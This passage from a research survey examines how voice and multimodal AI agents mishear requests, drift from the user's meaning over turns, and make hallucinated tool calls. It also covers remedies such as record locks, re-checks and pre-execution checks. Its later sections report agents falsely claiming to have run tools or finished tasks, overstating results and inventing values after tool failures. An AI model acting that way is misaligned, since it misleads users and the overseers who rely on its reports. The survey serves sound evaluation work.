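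Fan and colleagues conclude that the additional failures with speech come mainly from perception rather than reasoning. Ray and colleagues attribute a larger share to reasoning, but the two studies count different things. Fan and colleagues count every run with a misheard value, even when the mistake may not have decided the outcome. They also used a second copy of Qwen3-Omni as the caller, which produced speech directly from a description of the task. If the caller sometimes said a wrong digit, the agent could have written down exactly what it heard and still been wrong.

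Training reduced the problem. The researchers rewarded the agent for each tool call that worked and penalised it for each one that failed, and calls with a misheard value usually fail. The agent's success rate on the τ-Voice tasks then rose from 24% to 53%. It also recovered from mishearings more often, so part of the gain may have come from noticing errors rather than hearing better.

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, found a much smaller drop in scores when they converted 313 written requests into synthetic speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live fell from 73.0 to 70.4, GPT-Realtime-1.5 from 64.0 to 59.2, and Qwen3-Omni from 62.2 to 60.4. Each item tests one point in a conversation, so an early mishearing can't cause errors later in a long call.

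When a model got an item right in text but wrong in speech, the most common error was a wrong argument value, which accounted for 57% of these failures for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In another 26% to 37%, depending on the model, the error was in deciding whether to use a tool. Speech can therefore change what a model decides to do, even when the words are the same.

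In a text-only variation, rewording the requests to make them vague lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by 24.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the move to speech. An assistant that overhears conversations has to handle both vague wording and speech.

All four of these studies used synthetic callers. Negi and colleagues found that only 5 of 21 task-completion benchmarks for voice agents use real human speech, including *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. Real callers mumble and trail off, so the loss from mishearing is probably larger in practice.

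### Misheard or invented?

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to book the dentist for the thirtieth, and the tool call it sends contains the thirteenth and a phone number for the clinic. The date looks misheard and the phone number may be invented, but the call alone isn't enough to confirm either.

A developer can locate the error by running the same agent again with a correct transcript in place of the audio. If the date changes to the thirtieth, the error came from the audio. If it stays at the thirteenth, the agent went wrong after hearing. If the tool call still contains a phone number that appears in neither the transcript nor her contacts, the agent made it up. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark by giving every recording a "text twin", an exact transcript that the same system reads.

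One rerun isn't enough, because models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Laskar and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni was right in text but wrong in speech on 329 of almost 1,900 spoken items (about 18%), yet its overall score fell by only 1.8 points. The two figures use different scoring rules, but they suggest the model also got many items right in speech that it had got wrong in text. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, so a developer should run both versions several times and compare how often the error appears in each.

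The transcript also has to record what the caller said, which may differ from what a script told the caller to say. Besides removing mishearing, the transcript leaves out tone of voice, which sometimes should change what the agent does, and presents the whole request at once. An agent that acted on "Friday at three" before the caller's correction arrived would get the time right when given the full transcript, so its error would look like a mishearing even though it had heard every word. Feeding in the transcript piece by piece, at the speed of the original speech, would show that the agent had acted too early.

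The hardest case is when the agent can't make out a number and guesses it. A clean transcript would correct the tool call, so the error would again look like a mishearing, when the agent should have asked the caller to repeat the number. One more run, with the number marked as inaudible in the transcript, can test for this. An agent that guesses will make up a number, where a careful one would ask for it.

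## Semantic drift over several turns

Semantic drift is a gradual departure of an agent's output, over turns or steps, from what the user meant or what the evidence shows. An error counts as drift in this strict sense only if the agent was right at first and its later output is wrong for the step it belongs to. An agent hasn't drifted if it moves from an account to the account's owner because the user asked it to email the owner, or if it changes course because the user changed her mind.

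Researchers use the word more loosely, for at least four kinds of failure. Each can be drift proper or an error from the first turn:

| What the agent loses | Drift proper | Error from the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's goal | It looks for a free hour, as asked, and ends up rearranging the week | It takes "find a free hour" to mean "book one" |
| A stated requirement | Its first two suggestions avoid Friday, as asked, and its third is on Friday | It never takes in the request to avoid Friday |
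| The right person or record | It adds a note to the right customer's account, then edits another customer's | It opens the wrong customer's account |
| What the image or sound shows | Its reasoning first puts the dentist at three, as the screenshot does, and later at four | It misreads the screenshot |

The user may see the same mistake either way, so a developer has to check the first step to tell the two apart. ProVoice-Bench can't show drift in this sense because it has a single output per case.

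*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) describes "objective drift", in which small execution errors add up until the agent has lost track of the goal. In its text-only tests, scores fall as tasks get longer. A low success rate on long tasks doesn't prove drift, though, because an agent with a constant 5% chance of error at each step would complete 60% of ten-step tasks and only 21% of thirty-step tasks. A per-step error rate that rises during a task would be better evidence.

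### Why a correct start may not last

Many agents keep no separate note of what the user meant. At each step, the model works it out again from the conversation so far, including its own replies and the results of its tool calls. A correct start can then go wrong in three ways:

1. Early details lose influence. The user states a requirement once. Every reply, file and tool result adds material that the model could draw on instead, until it produces something that fits the recent material and breaks the requirement.
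2. The agent builds on its own mistakes. It guesses a missing detail, and the guess enters the conversation, where it looks like an established fact. The next step relies on it and adds more text that agrees with it.
3. The agent resolves pronouns afresh. The user names a record once and then says "it" or "that account". The model has to work out the reference again at each step, and may settle on a record with a similar name.

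### When "that account" becomes another customer

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied the third problem in text-only office tasks. One task involves two customers with similar names, Northwind Global and Northwind Labs. Dana is the owner of the Global account and Sam of the Labs account. The table shows two ways an agent could get the task wrong:

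| Instruction | Correct record | Agent that drifts | Agent that starts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pull up the Northwind Global account | Global | Global | Labs |
| 2. Add a call note to it | Global | Global | Labs |
| 3. Update its renewal date | Global | Labs | Labs |
| 4. Email that account's owner a summary | Dana | Sam | Sam |

At step 3, the drifting agent takes "its" to mean Labs. By step 4, it takes "that account" to mean Labs too, so it looks up the owner of Labs and emails Sam. The agent has chosen the right tool every time, and the last step follows sensibly from the one before. The email call alone would not reveal the error.

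Suresh Babu and Indukuri score only actions taken with the right tool, and the search in step 1 doesn't count. They then define two measures:

- Drift: the first action used the right record, and at least one later action used a wrong one.
- Error propagation: the first action used a wrong record, and at least one later action did too.

No run can count as both, so a remedy can't improve one score by moving failures into the other.

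They wrote 200 tasks and tested eight models, from the small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5. Without any remedy, the agents drifted in 18% of the runs that began correctly. In the 128 runs with at least three actions, the agents used a wrong record in 3% of the first two actions and 28% of the third actions. A constant error rate wouldn't produce that jump. But some of the increase may come from harder instructions, since the third action in the Northwind task requires a person instead of an account.

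When the models drifted, the right record was still in their input, which listed the instructions so far and the record chosen for each at every step. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with several records sharing a name, so 18% isn't an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use.

### Locking the record

One remedy is to store the first record the agent chooses and make every later step use it. This eliminated drift and kept the error rate at the third action below 9%, but if the first choice is wrong, every later step uses the wrong record too.

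To measure that risk, Suresh Babu and Indukuri planted a false entry in the history, stating that the agent had already identified the wrong record. In the runs with a lock, they set the lock to that record as well. These are the totals over 1,280 runs for each remedy:

| Remedy | Wrong actions | Unnecessary questions | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
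| Re-check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Re-check by a second model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest increase, from 52 to 442. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment's design partly determined the direction of this result, because a lock set to the wrong record is almost certain to increase wrong actions.

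The size of the effect still gives a rough idea of when a lock is worth having. After a wrong start, the lock added about 1.4 wrong actions per run. After a correct start, it prevented the drift that otherwise occurred in 18% of runs. Assuming one wrong action in each run that drifted, the lock reduces errors overall only when the first choice is right more than about 89% of the time. These agents got the first choice right about 92% of the time, so a lock would have helped them slightly. In an earlier test by the same researchers, agents acting only once chose the wrong record in 24% to 26% of cases, and at that rate a lock would cause more errors than it prevented. The estimate also assumes that agents repeat their own mistakes about as readily as planted ones.

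Re-checking worked much better. Before each action, a second model received the wording of the first request and the list of records, but not the history, and decided which record the request referred to. Even Nova Micro in this role cut wrong actions by 79%. However, unnecessary questions almost tripled, and slightly fewer tasks were fully correct. That may be acceptable when it prevents an email to the wrong customer, but an assistant used through an earpiece can't ask questions that often.

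The re-check also works only if the first request identifies the record. The user in the Northwind task gives the full name once. When an agent overhears two people talking, they may never say the full name, because they both know which account they mean.

### Building on earlier replies

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports the standard experiment on long conversations. The experiment used 600 text-only tasks that models could do from a single instruction, and a simulated user revealed each instruction piece by piece. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes as they melt.

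All 15 models did worse when they received a task in pieces over several turns, and scores fell by 39% on average. On tasks that required tool calls, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9%. It scored 98.5% when it received the same pieces together in one message, so the pieces contained everything it needed.

Much of this isn't drift in the strict sense, because the models were often wrong from their first attempt. They tried to give a full answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on that answer when the facts arrived. The models could still do many of the tasks, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled.

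Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models, again in text only. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Looking up information doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that ten models' scores on factual questions fell by 17% on average without a search step, and still fell with every search method tested.

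To test whether a model's own replies cause the trouble, Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model regenerate its final answer. Scores on tool-call tasks rose by 22.3 points, and all five models improved. In a smaller comparison, filler as long as the original replies worked just as well, so the gain didn't come from having less text to read.

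On coding tasks, the same change lowered scores by 13.3 points, probably because the earlier replies contained useful work. Across all tasks, it raised scores by only 2.7 points. Among tasks scored as right or wrong, it turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. An agent that discarded all its earlier replies would therefore lose useful work along with its mistakes.

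Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, removing a single reply could improve the result, although most replies made no difference. Some of these gains were luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential changes twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

A reply's distance from the final request had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (−0.005). An early mistake can apparently do as much harm as a recent one, so a developer can't fix the problem just by trimming the oldest part of a conversation.

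Training can restore much of the performance that models lose when instructions arrive in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a method that recovered 75% to 100% of this loss. On the text-only tool-call tasks, five models' scores rose from 28–45% to 66–89% after training.

### Losing track of a multimodal task

Laban and Hayashi found that models' answers depended most on the first and last turns of a conversation and neglected those between. A requirement that the user adds halfway through is therefore more likely to be overlooked than the opening request.

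*Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks that involve sound, images and video. An agent gets a folder of 5 to 12 files and has to combine them, often with information from the web, into a report or data file. The best of 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 65.9 out of 100 over 380 tasks.

The researchers distinguish local errors from what they call task-state drift. A local error concerns one operation, such as misidentifying the speaker in a video or looking up the release date of a different film with the same title. Task-state drift means losing track of requirements, evidence or progress. In one of their examples of drift, an agent finds the correct dates for two people but then swaps them in the final file.

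In another example, an agent analyses one recording when the task was to compare two. The researchers count this as drift even if the agent never considered the second recording, so their totals probably include some errors from the first turn.

The proposed remedy has two parts. The agent keeps a checklist of requirements, findings and gaps, and the software adds the latest version to every request. The agent also writes notes on each image, recording or video it opens. The software then removes the original from the conversation, but the agent can reopen the file.

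With both parts in place, two Gemini models omitted or wrongly dropped a requirement 191 times, down from 272. Perception errors barely changed, from 414 to 407. A checklist that reminds an agent to compare two recordings can't correct what the agent misheard. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, identified these errors, so the counts depend on its judgement.

The researchers also tested each part separately:

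| Score out of 100 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Notes in place of media | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Checklist | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Both | 60.7 | 65.0 |

Once an agent had the checklist, replacing the media with notes cut total input by 42% for Flash and 53% for Pro, but raised their scores by less than a point. Conversation length therefore seems to matter less than whether the agent still has a list of its requirements. But as with the record lock, the agent fills in the checklist and nothing verifies it, so a requirement wrongly marked as done would stay that way until the agent noticed.

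How well an agent retains past evidence also depends on the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this in multimodal personal agents under three conversation states. GPT-5 used the right evidence in all three states in 76 of 100 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly confused one source with another, and its score for this error rose from 5.1 to 27.0.

### Does drift level off?

Errors that feed on one another might be expected to grow without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a level, which reminders can lower. In text-only tests, they compared open models with GPT-4.1 at each turn of the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word:

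divergence = sum over all words of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Here q is the tested model's probability for a word and p is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is 0 when the two models agree completely. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the way it changed from turn to turn:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the expected change is zero when the divergence equals −a ÷ b, and this value is taken as the level at which drift settles. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4.

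The divergence stayed within a range, but the fitted lines are weak evidence that anything pulls it back. If each turn's divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, b would be close to −1, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was −1.05. With reminders, b for the 8B model was −2.44, which, taken literally, means that every departure from the level would reverse direction and grow by 44% at the next turn instead of shrinking. The conversations behind these estimates seem to have had only eight turns, too few to fit such a line reliably.

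Dongre and colleagues report that reminders consistently lowered the level, but their estimate for the 70B model rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The evidence for reminders is better in their customer-service conversations, where restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings by about half a point or more on a five-point scale. In Laban and Hayashi's test, repeating all the earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it achieved with a single full instruction.

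These results don't show whether wrong actions level off. In the customer-service conversations, the tested models played the customer and the researchers kept the agent's replies fixed, so a model's drift could not lead to a wrong tool call.

The measure also doesn't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a 99% probability to "Global" and 1% to "Labs", and the tested model gives the reverse. The divergence at that word is about 4.5, and it would be the same if the two words were "Sure" and "Certainly".

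A steady level of drift can still do growing damage. An agent that uses the wrong record in 10% of its actions has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten actions, if the errors are independent. A single error can harm a customer, for example by changing the wrong renewal date.

Results from medical question answering are mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' text-only questions and follow-ups. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped after the first question and then levelled off. GPT-5 lost 16.2 points after the first question, and Claude Haiku kept falling, from 72.3 to 43.8. The follow-up questions may have been harder than the first ones, so even these declines may not be purely drift.

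### Good questions followed by a bad script

Some failures in later turns are not caused by a change in meaning. Despite its name, *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle vague, incomplete or mistaken requests in text-only tasks, where they can ask for clarification.

In one case, a user asked for the "most significant result" from a set of files. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the ambiguity and asked three sensible questions. After the user answered, it planned to add up the numbers in each file and report the highest total. It failed because it kept making elementary scripting mistakes, such as setting variables wrongly and searching for the wrong pattern. The agent understood the request better at the end than at the start, so the failure was in execution, not semantic drift.

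Clarification often helps. When a request on an operating system or database lacked a detail, permission to ask questions raised every model's success rate by at least 11 percentage points. But on tasks that used outside services, the same permission cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 51% to 2% and Llama 4's from 56% to 7% when intentions were unclear. Bao and colleagues describe the drop on these tasks as universal, but GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 hardly changed on the same requests.

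The published cases suggest that the option to ask questions can disrupt an agent even when the meaning is clear. In one, a model that had written valid tool calls began omitting quotation marks and mismatching brackets once it had this option. In another, an agent without the option got an empty result from one service, moved on to the next part of the task and finished it. With the option, it gave up after the service's error without asking anything.

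## Hallucinated tool calls

A hallucinated tool call is one with no basis in the available tools, the context or the request. An agent can make one even when it intervenes at the right moment and keeps track of what the user meant.

Suppose the assistant has warned the woman about her dentist appointment on Friday at three, and she replies that she would rather keep the meeting and move the dentist. The assistant has three tools: one finds free time in her calendar, one adds an event to it, and one emails an invitation. None of them can contact the clinic. The assistant is right to respond, but it can hallucinate in four ways:

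| Kind of hallucination | What the assistant does | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that does not exist | Calls "reschedule_appointment" | The list of tools |
| A real tool that cannot do the job | Adds a "Dentist" event on Monday, while the clinic still expects her on Friday | Knowing what the tool does and what she wanted |
| The right tool with invented arguments | Emails the meeting invitation to an address it made up for her colleague | Her contacts |
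| A report of a call it never made | Tells her that it has moved the dentist appointment | The log of calls |

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts hallucinated calls by where a developer can detect them. A developer can catch an invented tool name by checking the list of tools, and a missing field or a value of the wrong type by checking the tool's declared format. Neither check catches a call that uses the wrong tool with arguments that happen to fit it, as with the "Dentist" event on Monday.

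A false report leaves the user with the same wrong belief, that software has acted for her, even though it involves no call. Researchers differ on what counts as a hallucinated tool call. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that models gave after using tools, has a label for answers that claim or offer something no available tool can do, so an offer to ring the clinic would count. SimpleToolHalluBench, the test in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), also counts a direct answer that should have come from a missing tool. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

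A model that fills in a value the user left out is not always hallucinating. If nobody has said how long a meeting will last, an hour is a sensible default, but an email address has no sensible default. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. Users would want this behaviour, but the description is the company's own account of its product.

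Two other faults can look like hallucinations. A misheard date is wrong, but it is based on what the assistant heard. If the assistant searches the user's calendar for a free hour that she has just named, the call is valid but unnecessary.

### From a decision to act to an invented call

A language model writes a tool call as it writes any other text, one token at a time, favouring likely continuations. Once it has begun a call, the likely continuations are a tool name and a value for each field. It can easily produce a plausible email address whether or not that address appears in the contacts. It asks a question or declines only if it favours doing so over writing a call that looks complete. On this account, a correct decision to step in can lead to a hallucinated call, because once silence is ruled out, a plausible call is the most likely output.

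Researchers have tested parts of this account, all with text-only agents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied calls to commercial data services. They first showed the models all twenty fields of one search tool for a task that needed only three, and the models filled 5.4 on average. Two models filled a field whose value they couldn't have known in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67). One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although the tool's description didn't mention wildcards.

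Five other models never filled a field of this kind. Showing a model more fields therefore gives it more chances to invent values, but doesn't force it to. Developers can reduce those chances by showing the model only the fields a task needs.

A required field is riskier when it has no fixed list of values. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a factory assistant built on Qwen3-32B used tools that accepted any text as a machine identifier. Across 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. In one case it invented an identifier for the bonding station, got an empty result, and reported that the station had no faults.

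The best evidence on whether agents ask when something is missing comes from *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026). It uses the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited text-only benchmark in which many requests have both a complete version and one that lacks a value or tool the agent needs. On 223 such pairs, seven models tried to make a change in 83% to 98% of the complete versions and 22% to 48% of the incomplete ones. The models evidently noticed many of the gaps but often went ahead anyway.

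When the missing item was a tool, the models called it by name in only 5 of 343 attempts and otherwise used other real tools. Some of these substitutions were resourceful, such as copying a file and deleting the original when the tool for moving files was missing. Of the attempts that Liu and Han could check, between 14% and 24% reached the intended result by another route. Some of the others were separate steps that the user had also asked for. Even so, this evidence suggests that a developer who looks only for invented names would miss most of the problems.

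Instructions changed how often the models guessed. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, it attempted 22.8% of requests with a missing value, up from 11.4%. When they told Gemma-4-31B to ask first, its rate fell from 21.7% to 12.0%. This supports the idea that asking and acting compete, and that the balance between them can change.

It is less clear why models lean towards acting, but the benchmark's scoring could encourage it. The scorer skips the turn with the missing information, so a model gets no credit for asking a question there, and asking a second one can make it fail the item. Telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the three groups of tasks tested, although the model became no better at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. A developer who trained for that score would be rewarding guesses, but Liu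 and Han don't show that any developer has done so.

The idea that deciding to step in makes a model more likely to invent missing values is also conjecture. In all these experiments, a user had already asked for something, whereas a proactive agent decides to act without being asked. Researchers could test the idea by giving a model the same incomplete information twice, once with a user's request and once after the model had chosen to interrupt, and comparing how often it invented the missing value.

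### Stopping a wrong call is not enough

If a model is about to invent an argument for a tool call, a developer might try to steer it away from making the call. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) examines what the model does instead. The paper uses When2Call, a text-only benchmark in which a model can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or say that it can't help.

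Their method acts on the model's activations. A small classifier reads them and estimates whether the model is about to make a particular error, such as calling a tool when it should ask. If so, the software adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one layer of the model, which shifts the decision towards the right option. Li and Li then recorded every decision the method touched in Phi-3.5-mini, a small model:

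| Decision before | Decision after | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The model gained 55 correct decisions overall (107 gained, 52 lost). However, almost a third of the wrong decisions that changed became different errors, and more than half of the right decisions that the method affected became wrong.

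Li and Li illustrate this with three requests about flights. In each case, the model was going to search for flights, and the intervention made it ask a question instead. In one, the user hadn't named a departure city and the model had invented one, so asking was right. In another, the user wanted information that no tool could provide, and the model asked for a flight number when it should have declined. In the last, the user had given every detail, so the search was right and the question was unnecessary.

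The results were better on Qwen3-8B, where Li and Li targeted cases in which the model called a tool but should have declined. Of 87 such errors, the intervention changed 52, and 38 of those became correct refusals. Random changes of the same size produced at most 8. The method broke none of the six correct decisions it touched, but six is too few to show that it is safe.

All the models had between 3.8 and 9 billion parameters. They only had to choose among the four options, not write a usable call, so a model that chose correctly could still have invented the arguments. An assistant in someone's earphones can also stay silent, an option When2Call doesn't include. A safeguard that blocks a bad booking could make such an assistant interrupt the conversation with a needless question instead.

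### Checking a call before it runs

Developers can also leave the model alone and check each call against the world before running it. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, did this for text-only coding agents, which read, edit and run software. Every call assumes certain facts. A command to run a file named reproduce.py, for example, assumes that the file exists in the current folder. If φ(a) is the set of facts that call a assumes, and s is the state of the project just before the call, then:

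H(a, s) = the facts in φ(a) that are false in s

Shan and colleagues define a call as hallucinated if H contains at least one fact. Their program, StateMirror, works in four steps:

1. It puts the proposed call into a standard form, including the code of any script the call would run.
2. It lists the facts that the call assumes.
3. It looks up each fact without changing anything.
4. If a fact is false, it returns a warning that names the mismatch.

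The check uses no language model and typically takes 1.5 milliseconds. When the program can't establish whether a fact is true, it allows the call.

Shan and colleagues first looked for hallucinated calls in 4,398 recorded runs of one coding agent. They found 9,595 among 120,801 calls, or about 8%, and these occurred in 44% of the runs. They sorted the calls by the false assumption:

| False assumption | Share of hallucinated calls |
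|---|---|
| A file, folder or path exists | 43.3% |
| A Python module or a name inside it is available | 41.9% |
| The call fits the tool's format or the editor's current state | 14.7% |
| The right software version is installed | 0.04% |

This definition is broader than the one in the calendar example because it includes a simple mistake about which folder the agent is in. It is also narrower because it leaves out a call that edits the wrong file if that file exists, just as a check of the address book wouldn't catch an invitation to the wrong colleague.

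StateMirror was tested on 2,508 calls from four coding agents, of which experts had labelled 1,401 as hallucinated. It caught 72.2% of the hallucinated calls, and 94.0% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.604 for the best of three language models that judged the same calls.

The comparison with the language models is less informative than it looks. More than half the test calls were hallucinated, so a program that flagged every call would have scored about 0.72 and beaten all three judges. StateMirror's record in live use is better evidence. It flagged 50 of 3,829 calls, and 46 of those 50 failed when they ran.

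Agents usually responded well to the warnings. Shan and colleagues sampled 100 hallucinated calls, showed each agent the warning, and asked for a replacement. In 95 cases the replacement no longer relied on the false assumption, although 7 of those relied on a new one. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a nonexistent name with a similar one that didn't exist either.

Better calls didn't help the agent finish more tasks, however. On 79 tasks where StateMirror had found a hallucinated call, the agent solved 48 with the warnings and 48 without, though the warnings cut its working time by 15.8%. Without a warning, the bad call would have failed with an error message, from which the agent could often recover. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, found a similar result when they gave reminders to text-only coding agents that were stuck in unproductive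 sequences of calls. The agents made a real change of course after 62% to 91% of the justified reminders, but fixed about as many bugs as before.

Checking a tool call before making it should be more useful when a wrong call would run without an error. A coding agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error immediately, but an agent that sends an invitation to a stranger gets no error and can't recall the invitation.

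### When the facts are in a sound or a scene

A coding project suits this kind of check because a program can look up exactly which files the project contains. A program can also check some of what a calendar assistant relies on, such as whether an event exists, whether a date falls on a Friday, or whether an email address is in the user's contacts.

An assistant can't look up who has just spoken. Suppose it adds a colleague to a meeting because it heard her agree to come. The tool call is correct only if she said yes and the voice was hers. To check this, a developer needs a second system that recognises speech and speakers. That system will also make errors, perhaps the same ones if it was trained similarly. The device must also have kept a recording for the system to check, which the people in the room may not want.

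A scene keeps changing, so a camera check that finds a doorway clear may be out of date by the time the robot reaches it.

Recognition gives probabilities, while a file search gives a yes or no. StateMirror lets uncertain assumptions through. A multimodal agent that followed the same rule would leave many of its calls unchecked, but one that blocked every uncertain call would prevent much useful help. Even in coding, StateMirror does worse when the facts are temporary. It caught only 53% of hallucinated calls from successful runs, mainly because many of the errors involved values or files that existed only while a program was running.

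A partial remedy would be to keep a timestamped transcript and require the agent to link every tool-call argument to a passage in it or to a stored record. This would expose an invented address, which has no source, but not a misheard date, because the transcript would contain the same mistake.

### Calls that change nothing

Multimodal agents also make many calls they don't need. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which answer questions about images and can write and run code to crop an image or do a calculation. When asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, one agent wrote code that reloaded the photograph unchanged, then answered.

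The researchers compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent with instructions not to use tools, and a separate model trained to reason only in text. At least one of these also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. Two alternatives have two chances to succeed, which raises these figures. The comparison of each agent with its own tool-free version is stricter. It covers only questions on which the agent called a tool:

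| Outcome (% of questions) | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Wrong only with tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

When DeepEyesV2 called a tool and answered correctly, it would also have been right without the tool about 85% of the time. For Thyme, the figure was about 94%. Having tools introduced errors about as often as it corrected them.

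Guo and colleagues also kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but blanked out the results. The model's pattern of right and wrong answers stayed closer to the original than when it had no tools, so writing the call seems to have affected its answers even without a result. The researchers describe much of this tool use as a "learned reflex". Thyme depended slightly more on the results than on the calls.

Some of these calls may have been sensible checks, because an agent can't always know in advance that it would be right without them. Similarly, a person who is fairly sure of a dentist appointment still looks at the calendar before rearranging the day. But reloading an unchanged photograph can't be defended as a check. The study used still images with a question already asked, so it can't show how often a live assistant makes needless calls, each of which would also delay the reply.

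### Claiming to have used a tool

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. Such claims can come partly from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined text-only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and found that the share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

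The commercial models had 469 wrong runs without a tool call in which no result came back. In 462 of these, the model wrote both an action and a final answer in a single output. The software prioritized the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. For example, an assistant might write a call to move a meeting and then add "Done, it's at half past four," and the user would hear only the confirmation.

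A different interface can prevent some of this fabrication. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with that software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. The fabrication rates therefore depend on both the model and its software. Developers can make the software pause the model after each call until the tool returns a result.

Newer models also admit more often that they lack a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a request needed a tool the model didn't have, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out both a fake call and a fake result. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim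 to have finished a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and Mythos Preview still hallucinated in about one case in seven.

Inaccurate reports by coding agents made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour in a study of 20,574 coding sessions, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Most such reports don't invent an action. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 misleading claims, and only 13 of them misstated whether an action had occurred, when it had, or what it had changed, while 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, the agent announced "All clean" when the record showed only that a check had run, not that it had found no errors.

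A log of calls would expose the 13 false claims about actions but few of the others. It also wouldn't expose the fault that *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes, in which a valid call reaches a working tool, the tool returns nothing usable, and the model states a value anyway. If the calendar search fails and the assistant still tells the woman that she is free at half past four, the log will show that it did search. In Li and colleagues' tests for *SilentProbe*, 94 runs ended with an empty result because the service didn't recognise a search term. In 41% of those runs the agent told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure. To catch these errors, a developer has to compare what the agent told the user with what the tool returned.

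## What changes when the same model thinks before acting

An agent that has all the facts but fails to combine them might do better if it wrote out its reasoning before acting. Xu and colleagues conclude that it does, and that chain-of-thought helps close the gap between deciding to speak and responding well. They ran three of their four models on ProVoice-Bench with and without thinking. The last column gives the conditional execution score (q), calculated from their figures in the same way as before:

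| Model | Thinking | Recall | False positive rate | Response accuracy | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Off | 0.687 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-Omni | On | 0.742 | 0.169 | 0.759 | 0.93 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | Off | 0.941 | 0.866 | 0.393 | 0.69 |
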